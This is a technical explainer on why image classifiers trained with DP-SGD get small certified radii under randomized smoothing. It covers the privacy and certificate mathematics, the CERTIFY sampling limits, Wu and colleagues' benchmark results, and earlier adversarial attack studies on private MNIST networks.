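# Certified robustness of differentially private models: why DP-SGD alone gives small certified radii under randomized smoothing

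## What differential privacy and randomized smoothing each guarantee

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any single record in its training data. Certified robustness guarantees that when the trained model classifies an input, no alteration within a given distance of that input can change the predicted class. A hospital that trains a classifier on its patients' scans might want both guarantees.

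DP-SGD, the standard way to train deep networks with differential privacy, is a form of gradient descent that limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise to every update. Randomized smoothing is a common way to certify robustness, and it takes a vote among a network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. A network trained with DP-SGD can also be smoothed, and the resulting certificates are valid, but their radii are usually small. Experiments are needed to determine whether privacy causes the small radii, and interpreting those experiments requires an exact statement of both guarantees.

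### Differential privacy and the DP-SGD step

Suppose that two training sets D and D′ differ in one example, an image with its label that is present in one set and missing from the other. A randomized training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The outcome is the trained network's weights. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including the example can make any event at most about 1.11 times as probable. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. δ allows for a small probability that the multiplicative bound fails. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget.

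DP-SGD comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues. They assume an adversary who knows the training procedure, can read the weights and may even control the training data other than the example being protected. They recommend a δ below 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. Each step of the algorithm starts by drawing a random batch that includes each example with probability q = B/N, so the batch holds B examples on average.

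1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss for each example separately. (Ordinary gradient descent needs only the average.)
2. Clip each gradient to norm at most C, replacing gᵢ by gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of norm 5 shrinks to a fifth of its length and keeps its direction, while a gradient of norm 0.5 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by B.
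4. Move the weights a small distance against this noisy average.

Clipping limits each gradient to norm at most C, so adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. The noise is scaled to ρ times this bound, so the privacy loss of a step depends on the noise multiplier ρ and the sampling rate q. The clipping bound C sets the scale of the noise but, as *Lap2* (2026) notes, does not itself enter the privacy accounting. C does affect learning, however. Abadi and colleagues observed that a small C can turn the average clipped gradient away from the true one, while a large C adds more noise. Their rule of thumb was to set C to the median norm of the unclipped gradients.

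A training run takes thousands of steps, and each one uses some of the privacy budget. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant to track the total. It works with the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under D and its probability under D′. This loss is random because the outcome is random. The accountant bounds the logarithms of the loss's exponential moments at each step, adds these bounds over all the steps and converts the total into an (ε, δ) pair. With ρ = 4, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε ≈ 1.26 for a hundred passes over the data, where the best earlier general theorem gave 9.34. For four hundred passes it gives 2.55, compared with 24.22. Quadrupling the number of steps thus roughly doubles ε, in line with their theorem that the noise needed for a fixed ε grows with the square root of the number of steps. *Differential Privacy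 in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes later accountants based on related ideas, including Rényi and Gaussian differential privacy.

The noise that DP-SGD adds during training lowers accuracy. On clean test images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. The same kind of network trained without privacy reached 98.3% on these images.

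### The smoothed classifier and its certificate

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network returns another class. Many defences have worked until someone devised a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that holds against every attack within a given distance. They start from any base classifier f and define the smoothed classifier g as

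g(x) = the class c for which Pr[f(x + η) = c] is largest, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

In words, g returns the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ lands on the input.

Suppose that f returns class A on these noisy copies with probability at least pA, and returns any other class with probability at most pB. An attacker shifts the input by a vector v. Can the prediction change? Nothing is known about f apart from the two probabilities, so the proof looks for the worst f that is consistent with them. The shift replaces a Gaussian cloud centred on x by an identical cloud centred on x + v. At any point z, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far z lies in the direction of v. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, class A therefore loses the most when it occupies a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to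 v and which lies on the side that the attacker moves away from. Before the shift this half-space holds probability pA. Afterwards it holds

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖v‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The same reasoning shows that a rival class gains the most when it occupies a half-space on the opposite side, and that it then holds at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖v‖/σ). Class A still wins as long as the first expression exceeds the second. Solving for the length of v gives the certified radius:

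r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

People usually bound the rival class's probability by pB = 1 − pA, so the formula becomes r = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.64 if the base classifier keeps the right class on 90% of the noisy copies, and about 0.13 if it does so on 60%. The next table repeats this calculation for three noise levels, and its last row previews the limit that sampling imposes.

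| Probability of the top class under noise | r at σ = 0.25 | r at σ = 0.5 | r at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| All of 10,000 samples agree (α = 0.001) | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |

Along each row, the radius grows with σ, but more noise also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers pA and offsets at least some of the gain. The simpler formula can also understate the radius, especially for networks with low-confidence predictions. Suppose a network returns the right class on 45% of the noisy copies and no other class on more than 20%. At σ = 0.5, the two-sided formula gives a radius of about 0.18, while the simpler one gives no certified radius because pA is below one half.

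Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight in the sense that, for any shift longer than r, some base classifier with the same pA and pB has a smoothed prediction that changes. When the base classifier is linear and has two classes, r is exactly the distance to its decision boundary. For a particular network, though, r may be much smaller than the true robust radius, so a small certified radius doesn't show that an attack exists just outside it. For example, they constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version predicts the same class everywhere, even though the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

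### CERTIFY and the ceiling on the radius

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY procedure estimates it by sampling in two rounds. It first runs a small number of noisy copies of the input through the network (100 in their experiments) and takes the most frequent class as its guess for A. It then draws a fresh, much larger sample of n copies, counts how many fall in class A, and computes a lower confidence bound on pA that fails with probability at most α. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the bound in place of pA. Otherwise it abstains. It uses a fresh sample for the bound because the class that wins the first count tends to look more probable on that sample than it is.

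The confidence bound lowers every radius a little. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies fall in class A, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the radius is about 0.61 instead of 0.64. The bound also limits how large a radius can be. Even if all n copies fall in class A, the lower bound on pA is only α^(1/n). For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99931, and Φ⁻¹(0.99931) is about 3.2. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 at σ = 0.25, 1.6 at σ = 0.5 and 3.2 at σ = 1, even for a network that returns class A for every input.

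The largest radius that can be certified grows slowly with the number of samples. With n = 100,000, the number Cohen and colleagues used, it is about 3.8σ, so ten times the computation adds another 0.6σ. Their 110-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, took 15 seconds to certify each image on a single graphics card. Radii from different papers are comparable only if σ, n and α are the same or the reader allows for the difference.

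### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

A certified radius applies to a single input, so researchers judge a model by running CERTIFY over a test set and summarising the results in one of two ways.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It falls as r grows and drops to zero at the ceiling. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues obtained 49% certified accuracy at r = 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and the same smoothed model had a standard accuracy of 67%. To certify anything at r = 3 they needed σ = 1, which gave 12% certified accuracy at that radius and reduced standard accuracy to 44%. An L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or a hundred pixels by a tenth of the full range.

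The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over the test set, counting zero for every input on which the smoothed classifier is wrong or abstains. Suppose the test set has four images. The classifier gets two right, with radii 1.2 and 0.4, and a third wrong, with radius 0.9, and CERTIFY abstains on the fourth. The ACR is (1.2 + 0.4)/4 = 0.4, and certified accuracy at r = 0.5 is 25%. The ACR also equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r, so a model can raise it by classifying more images correctly or by certifying the correct ones at larger radii. Two models with the same ACR may therefore have quite different curves, which makes the whole curve worth checking where a paper prints one.

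Both measures count wrong predictions as failures, and they need to. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class but does not show whether the class is right or whether an attacker has already altered the input. Its example is a classifier that favours the same class, with the same probability, at every input, and so certifies every input but is useless. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy would be 10%.

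### Why the first guarantee does not imply the second

Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of the trained weights can change when one training example changes, while a smoothing certificate covers changes to the test input with the weights fixed. Either guarantee can hold without the other. A training algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same network is perfectly private, with ε = δ = 0. That network may still have decision regions so jagged that noisy copies of any image are spread across all the classes, in which case CERTIFY would abstain on every input. Conversely, the ImageNet models of Cohen and colleagues have substantial certified radii but no privacy guarantee.

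DP-SGD adds noise to gradients during training, and the resulting weights are fixed by the time the network is tested. Randomized smoothing instead adds fresh noise to the pixels of each of the n copies of an input. Training with gradient noise alone, however much is added, therefore doesn't expose the network to noisy images.

The quantity pA connects the two guarantees. Cohen's theorem holds for any base classifier, including one trained with DP-SGD, and the radius depends on how often that classifier keeps the right class when noise is added to the image. Clipping and gradient noise in private training might lower this frequency. But ordinary training on clean images does not reliably produce a high frequency either, which is why Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) compared the two guarantees in *Augment then Smooth*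 and concluded that standard private training is not enough for strong certificates. This result could reflect the effects of privacy, the lack of training on noisy images, or both, and a comparison that changes the two together cannot separate their effects.

### PixelDP: the mathematics of privacy on the pixels of an image

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) used differential privacy to prove the first certificate from randomized smoothing. It treated a single test image as a database and its pixels as the rows. The method, PixelDP, adds a layer of noise to the network so that its class scores satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality for any two images within a fixed distance of each other. If the average score of the top class exceeds e^(2ε) times that of the runner-up, plus (1 + e^ε)δ, then no perturbation up to that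 distance can change the prediction.

PixelDP's ε measures sensitivity to changes in pixels and does not protect training examples, so a PixelDP network can memorise its training set. Lecuyer and colleagues call their use of differential privacy "completely different and orthogonal" to its use for training data. Training a network with DP-SGD gives no PixelDP guarantee without the noise layer. Cohen and colleagues named the technique randomized smoothing because their proof does not use differential privacy.

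Cohen and colleagues' radius is also much larger than PixelDP's. With pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, their bound gives 0.64, while the PixelDP bound, as they rewrote it, gives about 0.20. The PixelDP bound gives a smaller radius because it summarizes the effect of Gaussian noise in a single (ε, δ) pair. Lyu and colleagues' 2024 work on adaptive randomized smoothing avoids this reduction by using f-differential privacy, a finer definition that describes a noisy mechanism by how well any statistical test could tell two neighbouring inputs apart. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) restates this work.

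Consider a test that sees one noisy image and must decide whether the noise was centred on x or on another input x′ at distance r. If the test may raise a false alarm with probability a, Gaussian noise forces it to miss with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − r/σ).

The base classifier is such a test if any class other than A counts as a vote for x′. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − pA. Its miss rate is the probability that it still returns class A around x′, which must be at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). This bound exceeds one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is Cohen's radius. The mathematics of privacy therefore gives the tight certificate when it is applied to the test input in its sharper form.

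### What DP-SGD can certify by itself

DP-SGD directly provides one kind of robustness, which is resistance to changes in the training data. Suppose an engineer trains many models with fresh randomness each time and lets them vote on a test input. If a share p of all such models would vote for a class, then after an attacker adds or removes one training example, the share is still at least e^(−ε)(p − δ). With p = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, this is about 0.55, still a majority. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* strengthens this argument by using the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs that a mechanism satisfies, and covers attackers who add or remove up to R examples. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its certificates improve on those from an earlier analysis of DP-SGD. It also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both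 the training set and the test input, by adding Gaussian noise to the input and composing the two guarantees. The protection at test time comes from that added noise, so DP-SGD still contributes nothing to the certified radius around an input. Computing the expectations in these certificates requires training a large number of models.

### Smoothing a private model costs no further privacy

Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so any computation on the output of an (ε, δ)-private algorithm is also (ε, δ)-private, as long as it does not use the private data again. DP-SGD relies on this within each step. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains that once the gradient is noised, the algorithm can apply it to the weights without further privacy loss. Smoothing is post-processing of the trained network. It takes the weights, a test input and random numbers independent of the training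 set, and returns a class and a radius. If the network satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, so does its smoothed version, for any σ and any number of samples, and the engineer may choose both after training.

The exemption no longer applies if the training data are used again. An engineer who chooses σ by comparing several values on the private training images is using those images again and must account for that use. The exemption also doesn't cover changes to training. If the network trains on noisy copies of its training images, each copy carries information about the original, so the privacy analysis has to include the copies from the start.

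## How small the certified radii of DP-SGD models are

Smoothing a private network does not weaken its privacy guarantee, but it often gives poor certificates. For each of three image datasets, Wu and colleagues smoothed a network trained with DP-SGD and one trained without privacy, then compared their certified radii. On the hardest dataset, the private network had almost no certified radius, and the ordinary network did only a little better. On the easiest dataset, the ordinary network did slightly worse than the private one, so privacy alone cannot explain small radii.

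### The baseline experiment

Two of the datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each have 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale. MNIST shows digits and Fashion-MNIST shows items of clothing. Wu and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network from scratch on each. The third dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For this dataset, they took CrossViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further for ten passes over the data.

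The private networks satisfy differential privacy with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so including one training example can make an outcome at most about 20 times as probable, plus an additive δ. For CIFAR-10, this guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images, not the ImageNet photographs used to pretrain the network.

Wu and colleagues then smoothed every network with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and ran CERTIFY with n = 10,000 and α = 0.001. These settings cap the certified radius at about 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. The next table gives their results, with accuracies in percent. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered test images without smoothing. It does not vary with σ, because neither kind of training adds noise to the inputs.

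| Dataset | σ | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, DP-SGD | ACR, ordinary | ACR, DP-SGD | Certified accuracy at r = 0.25, ordinary | Certified accuracy at r = 0.25, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 99.14 | 98.13 | 0.581 | 0.606 | 83.6 | 88.3 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 99.14 | 98.13 | 0.308 | 0.344 | 31.8 | 50.0 |
| MNIST | 1 | 99.14 | 98.13 | 0.257 | 0.260 | 10.7 | 10.4 |
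| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.28 | 85.87 | 0.359 | 0.343 | 55.5 | 53.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 89.28 | 85.87 | 0.331 | 0.309 | 34.9 | 29.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 89.28 | 85.87 | 0.342 | 0.338 | 21.2 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 94.79 | 89.74 | 0.055 | 0.023 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 94.79 | 89.74 | 0.092 | 0.057 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.79 | 89.74 | 0.079 | 0.029 | 9.7 | 5.9 |

The private CIFAR-10 network classifies almost 90% of clean test images correctly. At σ = 0.25, only 3.3% of test images are classified correctly with a certified radius of 0.25 or more, so the network classifies at least 86% of the test set correctly when clean but without a certified radius that large. Its ACR is 0.023, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by about 6 steps out of 255.

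Most of the shortfall in the DP-SGD columns must come from something other than privacy, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 network also has a small ACR. Its clean accuracy is nearly 95%, but its ACR at the same σ is 0.055, about 7% of the ceiling. The private network reaches about 3%. Removing privacy therefore more than doubles the ACR but still leaves it close to zero.

On Fashion-MNIST, DP-SGD and ordinary training give nearly the same ACR. DP-SGD is behind by at most 0.022, but its certified accuracy at r = 0.25 is up to 7.7 points lower. On MNIST, the private network has the higher ACR at all three noise levels. The difference in certified accuracy is largest at σ = 0.5, where DP-SGD certifies 50.0% of the images at r = 0.25 and ordinary training certifies 31.8%. Wu and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD does not always lower certified robustness, and they contrast this with earlier studies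 that attacked private networks and found them more fragile.

DP-SGD lowers clean accuracy least on MNIST (1.0 point), where it has the larger radii, more on Fashion-MNIST (3.4 points), and most on CIFAR-10 (5.1 points), where its radii fall furthest behind. Perhaps private training lowers the radius mainly where it leaves the network less well trained. Three datasets are too few to establish this, especially as the CIFAR-10 network differs from the other two in architecture and pretraining.

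The ACR can stay nearly constant even when a network handles added noise badly. For the private Fashion-MNIST network, it is 0.343, 0.309 and 0.338 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, while certified accuracy at r = 0.25 falls from 53.2% to 13.5%. The maximum certifiable radius quadruples over this range, so a few images with large radii can keep the average up while most images lose their certificates. Fewer images reach a radius of 0.25 even though the share of noisy copies that the true class must win falls from about 84% at σ = 0.25 to 69% at σ = 0.5 and 60% at σ = 1.

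### Why a network trained on clean images fails under smoothing

Neither baseline network was trained on noisy images from these datasets, and the noise that smoothing adds is large. The noise has d independent coordinates, one for each pixel value, each with standard deviation σ. Its expected squared length is therefore σ²d, and for large d almost every draw has a length close to σ√d. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so at σ = 0.25 the typical length is 0.25 × 55.4 ≈ 13.9, assuming the noise is added to the original pixels and not to an enlarged copy of the image. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.18, so a draw shorter than 13 is extremely rare. For MNIST, d = 784 and √d = 28, so the typical length is 7 at σ = 0.25, 14 at σ = 0.5 and 28 at σ = 1.

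If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the longest possible image is completely white and has length √d, so the noise is σ times as long as a white image. Real images are shorter. A uniform mid-grey picture in the CIFAR-10 format has length 27.7, so noise with σ = 0.25 is half as long as the picture, and noise with σ = 0.5 is just as long. MNIST digits are mostly black. A digit drawn with 100 white pixels has length 10, and noise with σ = 0.5 is longer than that.

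The certified radii are tiny compared with the length of the noise. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 13.9, more than 50 times that of a perturbation of length 0.25. However, an attacker shifts the image in a single direction, and in any single direction the noise has a standard deviation of only σ. The noise is long because it combines thousands of small independent changes. It can therefore protect against shifts of a few tenths, but not against shifts as long as the noise itself.

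Cohen and colleagues used the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussian noise to explain why the base classifier needs special training. A Gaussian distribution in many dimensions puts almost no probability near its centre, so noisy copies of an image are almost never close to the image. At moderately high σ, the noisy images and the natural images occupy almost separate regions of the input space. Ordinary training fits the network to labels only in the region of natural images, so it does not directly train the network to classify noisy images correctly, although the network may still do so.

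The length of the noise matters because the network is nonlinear. Smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its prediction unchanged at every σ, since the noise shifts the score up as often as down. But the layers of a deep network respond to edges and textures, and dense noise can trigger these responses across the whole image at once, in combinations that never occurred in training.

Noise of the same length can also do different amounts of damage. Noise has a length of about 14 both for MNIST at σ = 0.5 and for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, but at r = 0.25 the private MNIST network certifies half its images and the private CIFAR-10 network certifies 3.3%. Part of this difference arises because certifying that radius takes a smaller majority at σ = 0.5 than at σ = 0.25. The rest may come from the images, since a digit's few thick, bright strokes remain visible through heavy noise, or from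 the networks. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

Later work on non-private networks shows the same dependence on noisy training images, a weakness Wu and colleagues also found in their ordinary baseline. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothed CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained with noise and others without it. Certified accuracy was much lower for those trained without noise. They treat this as one of the two main practical limitations of randomized smoothing, along with the computation that sampling requires. An off-the-shelf network typically needs retraining before Cohen's theorem gives it a useful radius, and retraining takes time and can lower clean accuracy.

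### Why gradient noise does not prepare a network for noisy images

DP-SGD also uses Gaussian noise, but learning through noisy updates does not necessarily make a network tolerant of noisy images. DP-SGD adds the noise to gradients it has already computed on clean images. The loss at every step therefore measures how well the current weights classify clean images, and it does not penalize weights that would misclassify every noisy image.

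The gradient noise also moves the weights by the same amount whatever the images contain. DP-SGD draws it once per step for the whole batch, with one coordinate for each weight.

In a simple network where each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, Σ wₖxₖ, the gradient for the weight wₖ is proportional to the pixel value xₖ. If a corner pixel is black (xₖ = 0) in every training image of a digit, its gradient is always zero, so the training data never correct its weight. DP-SGD still adds noise to that weight. With learning rate λ and average batch size B, the noise accumulated over T steps has a standard deviation of λρC√T/B.

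The random weight has no effect on clean images, because the corner pixel is black and the network multiplies the weight by zero. In a noisy copy the pixel is no longer black, so the weight adds a random amount to the sum. Gradient noise therefore makes the network in this example respond more erratically to noisy images. The example shows that training with noisy weights on clean images is no substitute for training on noisy images. It doesn't predict the radii of Wu and colleagues' convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and so has no weights specific to one corner pixel.

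DP-SGD could still affect certified robustness indirectly. Clipping and gradient noise change the final weights, and some weights handle noisy images better than others. The gap between 50.0% and 31.8% on MNIST at σ = 0.5 might be such an effect, although DP-SGD does not optimize for it.

### Comparison with a classifier that always returns one class

A useful yardstick for the weakest results is the classifier that always returns the same class. With ten equally common classes, it is certified up to the ceiling on 10% of the images, so its ACR is a tenth of the ceiling:

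- 0.08 at σ = 0.25,
- 0.16 at σ = 0.5,
- 0.32 at σ = 1.

On CIFAR-10, the constant classifier has a higher ACR than both trained networks at every noise level. At σ = 1, the private network's ACR is 0.029, less than a tenth of the constant classifier's. The constant classifier also has higher certified accuracy at r = 0.25, where none of the trained networks' six CIFAR-10 figures reaches 10%. At σ = 1, both networks also have a lower ACR than the constant classifier on MNIST and exceed it by only about 0.02 on Fashion-MNIST. At the two lower noise levels, both networks are well above it on these two datasets.

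An ACR below this baseline gives no evidence that the smoothed classifier uses the content of the image, but it does not prove that the network itself has collapsed to one class. The private CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5 certifies 9.8% of the images at r = 0.25, which is close to the share of a single class. Even if those images supplied the entire ACR of 0.057, their average radius would be at most 0.057/0.098, or roughly 0.58, whereas a constant classifier would reach 1.6. The network must therefore assign the noisy copies of a typical certified image to at least two classes. It might favour one class whenever an image is noisy, or it might still classify some easy images from several classes correctly. The published radii and accuracies do not show which is true, but counting how often the network predicts each class under noise would.

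The comparison with the constant classifier covers only what smoothing can certify. Without smoothing, the private CIFAR-10 network is right on 90% of clean images, while the constant classifier would be right on 10%.

### The MNIST images without a certificate

An average radius might be small because every image has a small radius or because many images have none. Wu and colleagues plotted the distribution of certified radii on MNIST at σ = 0.5. With ordinary training, DP-SGD and PSAC (the variant that changes the clipping rule), a large number of images have no certificate at any radius. The simplest version of DP-CERT, which adds noisy copies of the training images to private training, gives most images a radius above 1.0.

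With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, a class needs about 5,155 votes before CERTIFY can establish that it has a true majority. An image whose leading class wins 5,100 votes receives no certificate. Because CERTIFY requires a majority, some images in the spike may still have a clear leading class and a positive radius under the two-sided formula.

At this noise level, most of the images that the private network fails to certify at r = 0.25 are ones it classifies correctly without noise. Its clean accuracy is 98.13% and its certified accuracy at r = 0.25 is 50.0%, so these images make up at least 48% of the test set. The images that do reach 0.25 have an average radius between 0.44 and 0.69, depending on how much the remaining images add to the ACR of 0.344. Few individual images have a radius close to 0.344, because many have no certified radius and most of those certified to 0.25 have a larger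 one.

Raising the ACR by enlarging the radii of images that already have certificates would leave the spike unchanged. To remove the spike, training has to make the model classify most noisy copies of an image correctly where its predictions are now divided.

### What the experiment cannot settle

Wu and colleagues' table has one figure per entry and no error bars. If they certified all 10,000 test images, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 0.3 points for a certified accuracy near 10%, and about 0.5 points for one near 50%. The difference between 10.7% and 10.4% on MNIST at σ = 1 is therefore too small to be meaningful. The 18-point difference at σ = 0.5 is far too large to come from the choice of test images, but networks trained with different random seeds can also respond differently to noise, and the table doesn't measure that variation. The small MNIST advantages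 in ACR, between 0.003 and 0.036, are best read as showing no clear loss from privacy rather than a benefit.

The experiment also uses only one privacy level, ε = 3, so it can only compare training at that level with non-private training. If privacy shrinks the radius, a network trained at ε = 1 should generally have smaller radii than one trained at ε = 8, and networks trained at several budgets would show how quickly the radius falls. Wu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, mainly wanted to improve private training at a fixed budget, and the baselines serve that purpose.

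The most important omission is a non-private network trained on noisy images. Wu and colleagues report the other three combinations of privacy and noisy images: ordinary training on clean images, DP-SGD on clean images, and DP-SGD with noisy copies. They can therefore measure what noisy copies add to private training, but they can measure the effect of privacy only between networks trained on clean images. On CIFAR-10, both of those networks are below the constant classifier, and the ordinary one has so little radius to lose that even a serious effect of privacy would look small in absolute terms.

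Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks cannot substitute for the missing combination because they differ in architecture and in the number of samples per image. A fair test would train CrossViT-Tiny on the same noisy copies with and without DP-SGD, then smooth both networks identically. Even that test would add clipping and gradient noise together, so separating their effects requires experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed.

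## Attacks on private MNIST models with noise and clipping varied separately

Two early studies varied the noise and clipping of DP-SGD separately, then attacked the resulting networks. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) found that private networks were mostly easier to fool than ordinary ones, but seemed harder to fool when the clipping bound was very large. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) attributed that exception to the attacks failing. Zhang and Bu later reached a more favourable conclusion about private training.

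Both studies used networks that are tiny by today's standards, nearly all their results are for MNIST, and neither applied randomized smoothing. The studies are still useful because they show how much robustness can differ between networks with the same privacy guarantee.

### How the attacks work

Each attack searches for an adversarial example close to a given test image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the same amount s in the direction that raises the loss:

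x′ = x + s · sign(∇ₓL).

The L∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single pixel, so an FGSM perturbation has L∞ size s. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, s = 0.1 allows each pixel to change by a tenth of the full range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than s from its original value. It usually lowers accuracy more than FGSM because it can follow a curved loss surface.

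DeepFool estimates how far an image is from the decision boundary. Suppose the true class's raw score exceeds another class's by m, and the gradient of this difference has L2 norm G. If the difference kept shrinking at rate G, it would reach zero after a distance of m/G. The estimate is the smallest such distance over all the wrong classes, and it is exact for a linear network.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the L2 size of the change plus a penalty that applies while the network's score for the intended wrong answer is too low. It sets no limit on the size of the change, so its result is the size it needed. The Boundary Attack uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only those that leave the image misclassified.

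### What attacks can show about certified radii

A successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance from an image to the base classifier's decision boundary, while a certificate gives a lower limit on that distance for the smoothed classifier. An attack on the base classifier therefore cannot contradict a certificate, and can only suggest how the base classifier might behave under noise.

The suggestion holds exactly for a linear network, because Cohen's radius then equals the distance to the decision boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested whether nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet follow the same relation. For each image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest misclassified image. Most of the distances were close to the linear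 prediction.

That agreement holds for noise weak enough to cause only 1% errors, but smoothing uses much stronger noise. Tursynbek and colleagues estimated a mean L2 distance to the boundary of 1.965 for their ordinary MNIST network. If the linear relation still held at σ = 0.5, an image at that distance would keep its class on 99.996% of its noisy copies and reach the ceiling of about 1.6. Wu and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network had an ACR of only 0.308 at that noise level. The two networks differ, but the gap is so large that the linear relation probably fails under heavy noise.

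MNIST is also a poor dataset for inferring certified radii from attack results. Ford and colleagues examined an MNIST network trained on PGD examples, which resists small L∞ changes well. Under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, it classified 78.2% of the images correctly, while an ordinary network managed 96.9%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) similarly reports that training on noise helped significantly on corrupted MNIST images and adversarial training did not. Attacks on private MNIST networks are therefore good evidence about the decision boundary near clean images but weak evidence about certified radii.

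### DP-SGD compared with ordinary training

Tursynbek and colleagues trained a LeNet-style network, with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, for 50 passes over MNIST. They trained the private version with ρ = 1.3 and C = 1. They calculated its ε to be below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶, but their formula covers a single release of noisy data, not the roughly 11,700 steps of the run.

On clean images, the ordinary network reached 99.1% accuracy and the private one 96.5%, a gap of 2.6 points. Under PGD with 40 steps, the gap grew to 19.5 points at s = 0.1, where the ordinary network had 80.4% accuracy and the private one 60.9%. At s = 0.3, their accuracies fell to 1.0% and 0.2%, respectively. The largest gap under FGSM was 15.4 points, at s = 0.12.

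The private network's decision boundary was also closer to the images. The mean L2 distance fell 16%, from 1.965 to 1.654, and the mean L∞ distance fell from 0.154 to 0.131. Tursynbek and colleagues averaged only over correctly classified images, so the private network's extra errors on clean images do not explain the drop.

They also measured curvature, because earlier work had linked strongly curved decision boundaries to weak robustness. At 100 random test images, they computed the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The largest eigenvalue, which gives the curvature in the most curved direction, was about 100 times higher for the private network. This ratio probably overstates the geometric difference, because the loss is nearly flat when a network is almost certain of the right class. An ordinary network can therefore show low curvature because it is more confident.

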